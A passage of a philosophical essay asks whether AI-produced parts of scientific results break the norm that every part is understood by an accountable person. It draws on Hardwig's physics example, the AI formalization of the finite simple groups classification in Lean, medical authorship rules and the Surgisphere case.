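# Whether AI contributors break the rule that every part of a scientific result is understood by someone accountable

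## The rule, and the argument that AI breaks it

Teams now do most scientific research. One published result may rest on several separable parts, such as a lemma, a set of measurements, the calibration of an instrument and several thousand lines of computer code, each from a different specialist. The specialists depend on one another epistemically, meaning that each believes things based on work whose grounds they have not checked. Philosophers have discussed this dependence since the 1980s in social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through and with other people.

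The usual defence of the arrangement is that although nobody understands the whole result, each part has someone who understands it and vouches for it, meaning they tell the others it is sound and accept the blame if it is not. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that AI systems now generate hypotheses, run analyses and write papers. This challenges the defence, because some of what these systems produce may be correct without any human understanding why. Whether the defence covers such parts depends on exactly what it claims and on whether it ever described human science accurately.

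### A physics paper with 99 authors

The main example in the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a 1983 particle physics paper that reported how often high-energy photons produce charmed particles when fired into hydrogen. The paper was three and a half pages long and had 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig how the work was done. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. After that, the experimenters split into five regional groups, examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that showed charm. The West Coast group alone spent about 60 person-years analyzing its third of the data.

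Many of the paper's 99 authors would not even have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for. Most theoreticians could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the equipment. The few people who wrote the text did not mastermind the whole project either. They prepared a draft, the other authors corrected it, and the team met to argue about how to analyse the data.

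Hardwig concluded that a person can rationally believe something without having evidence for it, provided she has good reasons to believe that someone else has the evidence. He added that the chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence, because deference alone establishes nothing. In his five-person example, A knows that *m*, and B knows that *n*. C takes *m* from A and knows that *m* implies *o*. D takes *n* from B and *o* from C, and knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. E takes D's word for *p*. Hardwig argued that either D and E know that *p* "vicariously", without having all the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or no individual knows it but the community of five does. He left the choice to the reader, though he thought the community answer might be easier to accept, since it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand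 what it knows. The inferences that C and D use to connect other people's work can also be wrong, so they count as parts of the result too.

In a 1991 sequel, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, he took the other option, that individuals know vicariously, and argued that their knowledge then rests on the character of their colleagues. Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*, explains why this character must include competence as well as honesty. Honesty protects a result against invented data, but honest people can still be careless or inexperienced.

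Some people object to the view that so much depends on trust. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, report the common objection that a scientist usually has indirect evidence for what colleagues tell her, such as agreement among several sources, signs of sincerity, or a good record of predictions. They also report Miller's reply, which imagines two scientists who have exactly the same evidence that their colleagues are trustworthy. One colleague has good evidence for the claim in question and the other has defective evidence. Only the scientist whose colleague has good evidence gains knowledge, so the difference must lie with the colleagues. If Miller is right, it matters what a claim's original source is like, even when the people relying on it couldn't tell the difference.

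### Depending on work one could have done oneself

Susann Wagenknecht's *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014) distinguishes two situations that are mixed together in Hardwig's examples. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is translucent if she has the expertise to do the colleague's work herself and assess it thoroughly, and opaque if she lacks that expertise. Many real cases fall in between.

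The charm experiment can illustrate both kinds of dependence. A physicist in one of the five groups who accepts another group's measurements depends on them translucently, because she works on the same sort of photographs and presumably could have done the other group's share, given time. A theoretician who builds on the 47 events without knowing how to run a bubble chamber depends on them opaquely.

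The difference becomes clear when something goes wrong. *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* (Jebeile 2018) applies the distinction to Herschel, a space telescope that operated from 2009 to 2013. A series of programs, called the pipeline, corrected measurement errors in its raw data and turned the data into usable maps. Astronomers who used such programs generally hadn't written them and often had no chance to read them closely. They could pass on an error without noticing it, or notice something odd without being able to tell whether it came from the calibration, the measurement or the processing. At the end of the mission, scientists found mistakes in the maps caused by the processing. People could spot these from the maps alone, but fixing them required someone who understood the pipeline. Scientists revised the pipelines and redid the calculations, and the various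 products took two to four years to stabilize.

When scientists rely on work they can't fully assess themselves, they question the colleagues who did it and watch how well they answer. This works because there is someone to question. Wagenknecht observed the practice in the field, and Miller and Freiman describe it as a way of deciding whom to trust.

### Stating the rule

An exact version of the usual defence would be this:

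> For every part of a scientific result, at least one person both understands that part and is accountable for it.

The rule is that every part of a scientific result is understood by someone accountable for it. A person is accountable for a part when others can question her about it, she can give reasons for it, and she bears consequences if it fails. Many journals include a similar requirement in their authorship criteria, and Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, finds a similar condition implicit in what philosophers have said about instruments.

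The rule does not require that one person understand every part. Hardwig's example excludes that. But it does require more than that somebody understands each part and somebody answers for it, because the two might be different people. In symbols, let U(*h*, *x*) mean that person *h* understands part *x*, and A(*h*, *x*) that *h* is accountable for it. The rule is then

∀*x* ∃*h* (U(*h*, *x*) ∧ A(*h*, *x*)),

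which is stronger than

∀*x* ∃*h* U(*h*, *x*) ∧ ∀*x* ∃*k* A(*k*, *x*).

The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* describes misconduct cases, collected by the philosopher Hanne Andersen, in which junior researchers apparently fabricated data. Their senior co-authors had trusted them and were partly responsible for data they had not examined.

Understanding and accountability are valuable to other scientists largely because they are supposed to provide a way of catching errors. The person who understands a part can find its mistakes, and the person who will take the blame has a motive to look. Error-catching is therefore a third, unspoken component of the rule. An invented case shows how differently the three components work.

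Four specialists study the perch in a lake and report that the fish have become 5 millimetres shorter as the water warmed. Ines calibrated the thermometers, Tomas measured the fish, Ruth supplied the code that matches each catch to a water temperature, and Karim did the statistics. None of them could do another's job.

Suppose first that Ruth inherited the code from a colleague who has since died, and that she cannot read the language it is in. She puts her name to it anyway and is ready to take the blame. A reader then asks why the program discarded 212 fish from one summer, and Ruth doesn't know. Her colleagues can blame her, but she doesn't understand the code well enough to tell them whether the 212 fish matter.

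Now suppose the code came from an anonymous programmer who understood every line. The code may be excellent, but nobody can ask the programmer about the 212 fish, and the programmer had nothing to lose by cutting corners or making something up. The programmer isn't accountable, so the ordinary protection against dishonesty is missing.

Finally, suppose all four understand their parts and answer for them. Halfway through the survey, Tomas replaced his wooden measuring board. The old one had worn away by 5 millimetres at the zero end, so every fish read 5 millimetres too long, and the fish seemed to shrink when he switched boards. The entire finding is an artefact of that change. Tomas is skilled and honest, and would admit the mistake at once if he knew about it. But he threw the old board away, so nobody is likely to find out unless some of the early fish are still in a freezer. If they are,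 a student could expose the error by remeasuring them with a ruler, without understanding thermometers, code or statistics.

The Herschel telescope is a real case of scientists catching an error from outside. It carried a star-tracker, a device for establishing where the telescope was pointing, and tests in orbit showed that the pointing was inaccurate. According to Jebeile, the manufacturer refused to disclose the device's specifications because they were industrial property. Somebody at the company presumably understood the device, but the scientists monitored and improved its accuracy over several campaigns without that person's help.

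### Why a part is true, and how someone produced it

"Understanding a part" can mean understanding why it is correct or how someone produced it. For a lemma, the first is what matters, because the proof gives the reasons to believe it, however the mathematician arrived at the statement. For a measurement, the second is mostly what matters. The only reason to believe that a perch was 187 millimetres long is that someone laid it on a measuring board in a particular way. Code falls between the two, since a competent reader can work out what a short program does without knowing who or what wrote it.

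A part therefore doesn't break the rule just because an AI system made it. If a mathematician reads a lemma that an AI system proved, follows the proof and stands behind it, that part satisfies the rule. But a person may know how a result was produced and still not understand it. Jebeile observes that each step of a long numerical calculation can be intelligible even when no one can grasp the whole. Similarly, an engineer may know exactly how her team trained a neural network but not why a particular output is right.

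The sensible reading of the rule is that it requires the kind of understanding a person needs to assess the part. This is close to Wagenknecht's test for translucent dependence, and it requires more than being able to paraphrase. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish comprehension, the ability to explain a claim with its assumptions and limits, from critical assessment, the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. They think people will often still be able to comprehend AI results, but that heavy reliance on AI weakens critical assessment more readily than comprehension.

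### The argument

With the rule in place, the argument that AI breaks it takes four steps.

1. No one grasps the whole of a large scientific result.
2. Relying on such results was acceptable all the same, because each part had a human who understood it and answered for it.
3. Some parts made by AI systems have no such human.
4. So the precedent of divided human science does not justify relying on results that contain those parts.

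The conclusion is that "scientists have always trusted work they could not check" is not a good enough reason to rely on the AI-made parts, and that some other reason is needed. Those parts could still be correct, and relying on them could still be reasonable.

Heidari and Mohseni defend a version of this argument. They argue that depending on a human expert is acceptable because a member of the community still understands the result, and others can question and contest that person, whereas an AI output that no human understands leaves a gap in that understanding. Their conclusion is stronger than step 4 because they regard human understanding as one of the aims of science, so the gap would be a loss even if every AI output were correct. A reader who cares only about whether results are true can accept the four steps and reject the claim that human understanding is an aim of science.

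Step 3 can hold because understanding is missing, because accountability is missing, or because one party understands and another is accountable. The case that AI lacks accountability looks straightforward at present. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists penalties an AI system cannot undergo: dismissal, loss of a professional licence, prison and paying compensation to people it has harmed. An AI system's developers can face some of these, but a developer who answers for a model in general will seldom understand the particular lemma or block of code it produced for someone else. The accountable person and the person who understands (if there is one) are therefore unlikely to be the same.

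Step 2 is more exposed, and two of the three replies to the argument aim at it.

One reply is that the rule never held, because human science has perhaps always contained parts that no accountable person understood, and people trusted the results anyway. The senior co-authors in Andersen's cases and the silent maker of the star-tracker already fit the rule badly. Accountability may also have been weaker than it looks. Miller and Freiman note that Hardwig, in 1991, thought institutional sanctions for fraud were often absent or ineffective. If such cases are common, the precedent is broader than step 2 allows and may cover AI after all. A few such cases would not be enough to show this, though. Fraud by a trusted junior colleague is a failure by the standards of science, so it breaks the rule without refuting it.

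Another reply is that the rule held, but that reliance was acceptable because of reliability, meaning how often a source is right, which one can measure without knowing why it is right. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, defends part of this view. He argues that scientists need not trust their collaborators, in the sense of assuming that they actually have good reasons for what they report. They need only rely on them, which means assuming that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager relies in this way on a hitter who will miss more often than not. Machery's account still requires a colleague who tries. Extending it to AI systems means dropping that requirement and depending on measured reliability alone, a position that Heidari and Mohseni attribute to Ortmann. They answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, and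 that past accuracy does not guarantee accuracy in new domains.

A success rate describes a whole class of outputs and does not identify the bad ones. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 lemmas from a source that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The same calculation applies to human lemmas. The reliability reply therefore needs an account of how to find the bad lemmas, and it looks much stronger where there is a good mechanical check than where there is only a track record.

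The remaining reply challenges step 3 but not step 2. People can read what the AI system made, come to understand it and put their names to it, which restores the rule. The argument fails where they do this, so the worry is about cases where they don't. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability, and that a real approver needs adequate information, time, authority and competence. Time may be the scarcest of these if a machine can write in an afternoon what takes an expert a month to read. This reply is also hard to combine with the first one, since anyone who thinks science never followed the rule has little reason to have experts spend months restoring it.

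Which of the replies succeeds depends on the facts of particular cases. Three questions bring those facts out:

- Who understands the part?
- Who answers for it?
- What would catch an error in it?

The 99-author physics paper Hardwig discusses gives a human baseline. For any number in it, some subgroup of the team presumably understood how the number arose. All the authors signed the paper, including those who could not have explained that number, so many more people answered for it than understood it. Before publication, the co-authors corrected the draft and argued over the analysis. Protection against errors was looser afterwards, because scientists rarely repeat an experiment, Hardwig remarks, unless it is important and something about it seems fishy. But Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years, which would have had a fair chance of exposing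 a badly wrong measurement.

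## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof divided among specialists

Some mathematical proofs are too long for one reader, even though mathematics seems to be the field where the rule should be easiest to keep, since a competent reader can in principle check every line of a proof without instruments. The longest proof that humans have written is that of the classification of finite simple groups, which about a hundred mathematicians produced over several decades. In 2026 AI agents rewrote it in a form that a computer could check, so for this theorem we can compare what people answered for before and after AI systems joined the work.

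### The theorem and its length

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) gives the example of a cube, which can be rotated in 24 ways that leave it looking the same. Doing one of these rotations after another always gives one of the same 24, and each can be undone by a rotation in the set, so they form a group. Any finite group breaks down into simple groups, which can't be broken down further, much as 60 breaks down into 2 × 2 × 3 × 5.

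The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. Each of them is one of the following:

- a cyclic group with a prime number of elements
- an alternating group, which consists of the even rearrangements of five or more objects
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families, the groups of Lie type, which mathematicians construct over finite number systems
- one of 26 "sporadic" groups that fit into no family.

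The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the nineteenth century, and mathematicians discovered the other 21 between 1965 and 1974, though some were only predictions at first. Robert Griess constructed the Monster in 1980, seven years after he and Bernd Fischer independently predicted it.

Most of the proof goes into showing that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Mathematicians split the possible simple groups into cases according to their internal structure and handled each one separately, often with different techniques. Axiom puts the total at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Steingart's *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012) gives 5,000 to 10,000 pages in 300 to 500 articles. The gap between these estimates suggests that people never quite settled which papers made up the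 proof. Reading 15,000 pages at ten pages a day, a fast pace for this material, would take more than four years.

Almost everyone who used the theorem relied on others for its proof, and those outside group theory could not see clearly what they were relying on. The papers had named authors who knew one another, so at first sight the arrangement fits the rule well. Schievelbusch's *Report on a Talk on the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* describes a historical study of communication within a core of just twenty mathematicians. Steingart found that techniques spread largely through conversation and teaching, and that the printed proofs were a kind of shorthand for arguments people had already gone through together. The proofs were therefore much harder to follow for a reader who had only the printed papers than for one who could ask a specialist.

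### The quasithin case

One of the last cases was the quasithin groups, roughly the small ones among the groups that resemble matrix groups over number systems whose size is a power of 2. Geoff Mason announced around 1980 that he had classified them. The mathematicians declared the whole classification complete in 1981, and Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that all the finite simple groups had been found. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *classification of finite simple groups*, Gorenstein had been misinformed about the quasithin case.

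*Quasithin Groups* (Aschbacher 1998) explains what happened to Mason's proof, which was never published. A few people had copies of a large manuscript, but Mason had distributed it slowly, one section at a time, and people did not realize until the 1990s that it was incomplete. Michael Aschbacher, a leading figure in the classification, first wrote a continuation that began where the manuscript stopped and finished the case, assuming that everything Mason said he had proved was right. But lemmas seemed to be missing from the earlier part as well. Aschbacher, who had read the manuscript only superficially, thought that Mason had seriously addressed the problem and could have produced a proof with enough work, but by then Mason was working on another subject and had no interest in finishing.

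Aschbacher and Smith closed the gap by starting again. In a second paper, *Quasithin Groups* (1998), they date the beginning of their new and more general treatment to January 1996. They published it in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages, more than twenty years after the announcement.

Throughout that time, people knew that Mason was responsible for the quasithin case, and he was alive, competent and available to answer questions. But they were wrong about how much of it he had proved. Nobody could understand the missing lemmas because they did not exist, so the rule failed for that piece of the classification while almost everyone thought it held. A mathematician who cited the theorem in 1985 was relying on both the quasithin proof and a report that it existed, and the report was just as hard for an outsider to check as the proof.

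Vouching did little to shorten the delay. No journal had sent the manuscript to a referee, because it was unpublished. It also arrived in sections, so a reader who found something missing could reasonably expect it in the next one. Although Mason was accountable for the proof, no one could make him finish it. Colleagues could ask him about the manuscript, but the only way to get the proof was for other specialists to spend years on it.

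Using the theorem didn't expose the gap either. In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 were still open, largely thanks to the classification. Those successes are some evidence that the list of groups is right, because a missing group might have turned up during that work, but they're hardly evidence about the proof. A wrong calibration produces wrong measurements, which somebody may notice, but a gap in the proof of a true theorem doesn't produce wrong results, so someone has to examine the proof to find it.

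### Who knew the theorem

If no one had read the whole proof, and part of it didn't exist, it is not obvious that anyone knew the theorem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, use the classification to argue that mathematical knowledge can belong to groups. They begin by separating three things that a person might have:

- knowledge that the theorem is correct, which can come from someone else's word
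- knowledge of the proof, which means understanding its shape and key steps and how to carry out most or all of them
- knowledge from proving, which comes from correctly working through the proof, whether one invented it or is reading it.

Plenty of people could have the first of these, and a few leading group theorists presumably had much of the second, but it is hard to find anyone who had the third for the entire classification. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think the difficulty lies partly in how philosophers have described proofs. Those descriptions usually concern whether one person can survey the proof as a whole, become convinced by the steps without trusting the author, or trace a counterexample back to the step that failed. They argue that the best account of the classification's standing has to be social, and that more detail about individuals can't replace the social part. This is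 close to the second of the two options Hardwig offered for the physics paper he discussed, which is that the community has the knowledge.

The quasithin gap is awkward for that view too. Knowledge from proving, as Habgood-Coote and Tanswell define it, requires that the proving was done properly. Before Aschbacher and Smith, no person or group had done that for the quasithin case, so in 1990 the community did not know the theorem from proving it, even though the theorem was true and the community believed it. Treating the group as the knower solves the problem of a proof too long for one person, but not the problem of a part that everyone wrongly thinks somebody else has proved.

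### Writing the proof down while people still understood it

Even a complete proof can become inaccessible. Soon after the announcement, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a "second-generation" proof to simplify large parts of the argument and write it up carefully in one place, relying on only a few elementary textbooks. They also set out to prove the results that the original papers had called "well known". Aschbacher explained in 2004 that some proofs of these results were scattered through the literature and others had never appeared in it. A specialist might have been able to supply a missing proof on request, but other readers had no written version to consult.

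Steingart describes the danger as "uninvention". The papers would still be in the libraries, but only a shrinking community would know which ones mattered and how they fitted together. In 2015 Scientific American described ageing mathematicians racing to save the proof before they died. Gorenstein had died in 1992, before the first volume came out. Eight volumes appeared between 1994 and 2018. Solomon was already a professor emeritus when he reported on progress in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* in 2018.

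The rule requires that every part be understood now by someone who is accountable now. A paper that satisfied it in 1975 can therefore stop satisfying it if its author has died and nobody else has worked through the argument. A younger mathematician may be able to recover the argument from the text, but until someone does, that part is in much the same position as the code Ruth inherited in the lake survey. The second-generation volumes make such recovery easier, but it still needs people to do it.

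### What the AI agents found

On 26 October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, released the first complete formal proof of the classification. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents followed the first-generation proof, so most of their work was translating human arguments into Lean, where a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof has 43.1 million lines of code and that its sources include 715 papers and books.

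Axiom found errors in the human proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and hypotheses an author forgot to state. But Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages, and promised to publish the full list of errata. None of these departures invalidated the classification. A separate project, *FormaTheoria* (2026), found similar errors while working to formalize the theorem. For example, a standard textbook by Huppert misstates a theorem of Dickson by attaching a factor to the wrong one of two divisibility conditions.

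The most substantial problem that Axiom found was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification needs. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, sets out the definitions. An involution is an element *t* of a group *G* that is not the identity but gives the identity when applied twice. Its centralizer C(*t*) consists of the elements that commute with it. Write O(*G*) for the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements, a normal subgroup being one of the kind used to break a group into factors. Then *G* is unbalanced if, for some involution *t*,

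O(C(*t*)) ⊄ O(*G*).

PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, is an example. It is simple, so O(*G*) contains only the identity. But the centralizer C(*t*) of an involution *t* has 48 elements, and O(C(*t*)) has three. The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups with this property.

J. H. Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem depends on a false assertion. A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), gives PSL₂(49) as a counterexample. It also reports that the repair came out of work with Lyons and Solomon and drew on theory that Solomon had developed in 1976. A new theorem, called preservation of simple tops, fills the gap in the proof. The error did not make the Unbalanced Group Theorem or the classification false.

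Walter's proof is a harder case for the rule than Mason's. The quasithin manuscript was unfinished and unpublished, so one can say that mathematicians had relaxed their normal standards. Walter's argument was published under his name, and any specialist could read it and write to him about it, but the false assertion still survived for forty years. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell discuss, among other properties, the ability to trace a counterexample back to the faulty step. That didn't help here because there was no counterexample to the theorem. The agents found the fault because translating the proof into Lean required them to justify every step, including those that a human reader would pass over.

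It was also fortunate that the false assertion was found while Lyons and Solomon, who had worked on the classification for decades, could still be consulted. Thirty years later, an AI system might well have found the same error and a proof that avoided it, but there might have been nobody who could say whether the repair was the natural one or how much else had depended on the mistake.

### Definitions that nobody had checked

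A formal proof establishes exactly the statement someone wrote in the formal language. If the definitions in that statement are wrong, the proof may be flawless and still be about something other than finite simple groups.

In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote the statement of the classification in Lean by hand, using an axiom to leave out the proof. It says that every finite simple group is cyclic of prime order, alternating, of Lie type, or sporadic. This short statement relies on long definitions of those four terms, and "sporadic" alone requires a description of 26 complicated groups.

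The version that Axiom's system proved is in Tau Ceti, a library of formal mathematics in which AI systems write and review all the code. Humans decide what the library should cover and write the reviewers' instructions, which include looking for definitions that don't capture what they should. The project acknowledges in its description that definitions formalized by AI are untrustworthy at first, but expects people to gain confidence in them gradually as more theorems depend on them.

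In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of formal proof, examined the statement in a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti code from over 900 files. Around 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He wrote that Axiom's formal proof of the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

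That may sound circular, but there is a good argument behind it. Let *S* be the collection of all finite simple groups and *L* the list as Tau Ceti defines it. The formal theorem is that

*S* ⊆ *L*.

If an error in one definition replaced the Monster with some other group, the real Monster, which is a finite simple group, would belong to *S* but not to *L*. The formal statement would then be false and could have no correct proof. If the infinite families are right and each sporadic entry specifies exactly one group, a correct proof also shows that every sporadic entry is right, because the 26 real sporadic groups must fill all 26 sporadic places on the list.

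The main risk is a definition that lets in too much, because it makes *L* bigger and *S* ⊆ *L* easier to prove. If a careless definition of "Lie type" covered every finite group, the theorem would be true but worthless. Axiom's agents needed 43.1 million lines, which is evidence against an error that crude, but a subtler one could leave the formal theorem weaker than the classification while the kernel still accepted every line. A human checker should therefore worry most about definitions that are too broad.

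Independent constructions would help with the sporadic groups. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) explicitly builds fifteen of the 26 and proves their sizes and simplicity, but does not include the other eleven, among them the Monster. Someone could connect the two projects by proving that Höhn's groups are the same as Tau Ceti's, and the kernel could check that proof too.

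### What people answered for

Before 2026, people were accountable mainly for arguments. Walter was accountable for his, Aschbacher and Smith for theirs, and Gorenstein for the claim that the pieces formed a complete proof. Definitions were the smallest concern, because group theorists had worked with the sporadic groups for decades and would soon have noticed if two colleagues meant different things by "the Monster".

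In the formal version, this is nearly reversed. Cureton and colleagues name 31 contributors, eight of them credited for mathematics, and they answer for the project. If they had divided the code equally, each would have had about 1.4 million lines to understand. No one can reasonably be asked to vouch for every formal lemma in that much code, and the kernel checks the proofs so that no one has to. People must still vouch for the definitions, and according to Buzzard, nobody had come forward to do so for the sporadic groups.

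The newest mathematics in the project comes closer to meeting the rule than the translation into Lean does. Experts worked on the repair to the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and a paper explains it. For much of the rest, the agents followed published arguments, whose authors took responsibility for the papers but not for the Lean.

Ten days before Axiom's release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof is not worth much if nobody uses it. They had in mind theorems whose truth was not seriously in doubt, so checking them by computer added little. The classification doesn't quite fit, since the check exposed a published argument that had been wrong since 1986. But their complaint about understanding still applies. A young mathematician who wants to learn why the quasithin case works will get further with Aschbacher and Smith's 1,221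 pages than with millions of lines of machine-written Lean, so the formal proof doesn't remove the need for the second-generation volumes.

The formal proof greatly reduces what a person must read to rely on the theorem responsibly. Relying on the original proof meant trusting the mathematicians who wrote some 15,000 pages. If the kernel is sound, the part of the formal proof that most needs a human reader is about 5,600 lines long. A few specialists who know both Lean and the sporadic groups could read that much and publicly vouch for it.

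## Clinical trials and climate models: human research that strains the rule

A proof suits the rule well because it divides into lemmas that one person can read. People who think the rule never described science can find better examples in medicine and climate science. Doctors at hundreds of hospitals may contribute patients to a single study, and climate researchers run programs that several generations of colleagues wrote. If these fields have long relied on parts that no accountable person understood, AI-made parts may not change much.

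### What medical journals ask of an author

Medicine has written down something close to the rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends criteria for deciding who counts as an author. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have done all four of these things:

1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
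2. drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content
3. approved the final version
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are properly investigated and resolved.

Even in a large group, an author should also be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which other parts of the work, and should have confidence in the integrity of their contributions.

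These criteria require more accountability than the rule does, since every author answers for everything, whereas the rule requires only one person for each part. But they require less understanding, because an author can meet all four without following a colleague's statistics or looking at the raw data, if she has confidence in the people who did that work.

The fourth criterion is also unclear about what an author must do. It might require her to answer questions about any part of the work herself, which few specialists could do, or only to see that somebody looks into them. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, finds the second reading too weak, because a research coordinator who contributed nothing to the science could satisfy it.

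### Levy's argument

Levy's target is the policy of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which bars AI systems from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. His argument runs as follows:

1. Taking responsibility for a paper means being able to answer for it, that is, to assert its conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods.
2. An AI system cannot do this.
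3. In much of modern medicine, no human can do it for the whole paper either.
4. People who contribute to such research still count as its authors in practice.
5. Being unable to answer for a paper therefore cannot, by itself, be a reason to deny authorship to AI.

Step 2 is harder to accept now than it was in 2024 because current models can answer detailed questions about a proof they have written, though they still have nothing to lose if the proof is wrong.

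The argument depends most on step 3. Levy has in mind "radically collaborative" research, in which the work is so divided among specialists and sites that nobody grasps both the overall claim and how each component supports it. A doctor at one site of a trial may have essential expertise that no one else in the group has, but be unable to comment usefully on anything outside it, so she can't answer for the paper as a whole.

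Levy borrows the idea of answerability from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who distinguished it in 2011 from attributability and accountability. In *What's the Point of Authors?*, Habgood-Coote applies all three to authorship. A paper is attributable to the people whose achievement it is, and they get the credit. People are answerable for it if they can be expected to defend its claims, and accountable if others may blame them when it goes wrong. In the rule, "accountable" has a broader meaning that covers both answering questions and taking the blame.

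A scientist can deserve credit for a result without being able to answer questions about it. For example, a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors, and Habgood-Coote reports that a significant number of them had died by the time it appeared.

Levy offers three solutions. Journals could stop requiring accountability, and some AI systems may then already qualify as authors. They could enforce the ICMJE criteria strictly and give everyone who falls short a lesser status he calls "authorship-lite", but then much radically collaborative research would have no authors. Or they could require each author to be accountable only for her own contribution. Levy thinks this option would change current practice least, and it would still exclude AI.

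That option is very close to the rule. Using the earlier notation, where A(*h*, *x*) means that person *h* is accountable for part *x*, Levy's observation about medicine is that often

¬∃*h* ∀*x* A(*h*, *x*),

or in words, that no one person is accountable for every part. The rule can still hold for such a paper, because a different person may understand and answer for each part. Levy's argument is therefore a serious problem for the ICMJE's fourth criterion, at least on the demanding reading, but not for the rule.

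### Ghostwriters and borderline cases

Levy builds on earlier, more pessimistic work by the philosopher Quill Kukla. *Author TBD* (2012) discusses ghostwriting, in which drug companies have papers written by people whose names do not appear on them. Unlike most critics, who see a sharp break with the norms of authorship, Kukla argues that ghostwriting continues practices researchers already accept, because radically collaborative medicine is "in an important sense unauthored" to begin with. Levy reports Kukla's observation that a ghostwriter sometimes seems no worse placed to take responsibility for a paper than its official authors.

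Habgood-Coote cites research on ghostwriting suggesting that unnamed authors contributed to as many as a fifth of papers in medical journals. In a 2005 survey, 10 per cent of researchers with grants from the US National Institutes of Health admitted to assigning authorship inappropriately. These figures matter because the rule could still describe science accurately despite a few lapses, but a fifth of the papers in a field is more than a few. Still, a ghostwriter usually supplies the text, which can be sound when the data are flawed, or the reverse.

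Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argued in 2014 that widely distributed research faces a crisis of accountability, partly because the people involved have different interests and values. In a hypothetical trial, for example, 40 hospitals count heart attacks among patients taking a new drug. Doctors at 20 of them include patients with borderline test results because they worry most about missing a dangerous side effect. The other doctors worry most about losing a useful drug, so they leave those patients out. Every doctor can explain and defend her choice, but the pooled total mixes two definitions of a heart attack, and a reader can't correct for this without knowing which hospitals used which.

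Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla propose a remedy: modeling the collaboration itself, including the participants' interests and values and how these affect the result. This also makes sense under the rule, because the step that combines 40 hospitals' counts is part of the result, and someone has to understand it. A statistician who knows how each hospital classified its borderline cases can understand that step without being a cardiologist. If no one understands it, the rule fails for that step, however well the doctors understand their own patients.

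### Surgisphere

The best-known recent failure of vouching in medicine involved a much simpler part. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against COVID-19. The study covered 96,032 patients at 671 hospitals, according to the review *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden*, and reported about 30 per cent more deaths among those who took the drugs. The World Health Organization paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial, the British regulator asked for a pause in all trials of the drug, and France halted its trials.

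The data came from Surgisphere, an American company. Its founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

Nearly 200 clinicians, statisticians and other researchers soon signed an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020), listing ten problems. The paper reported more hospital deaths in Australia than had occurred in the whole country during the study period. Surgisphere explained that it had put one Asian hospital in the wrong category. The paper also reported that 49 Australian patients had received chloroquine and 50 hydroxychloroquine, although chloroquine was hard to obtain there. If the African figures were right, hospitals working with Surgisphere had treated nearly 25 per cent of the continent's COVID-19 cases, recorded 40 per cent of its deaths, and monitored heart rhythms with sophisticated electronic equipment. When asked for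 the data, the lead author, Mandeep Mehra, replied that agreements with governments and hospitals did not allow the team to share it.

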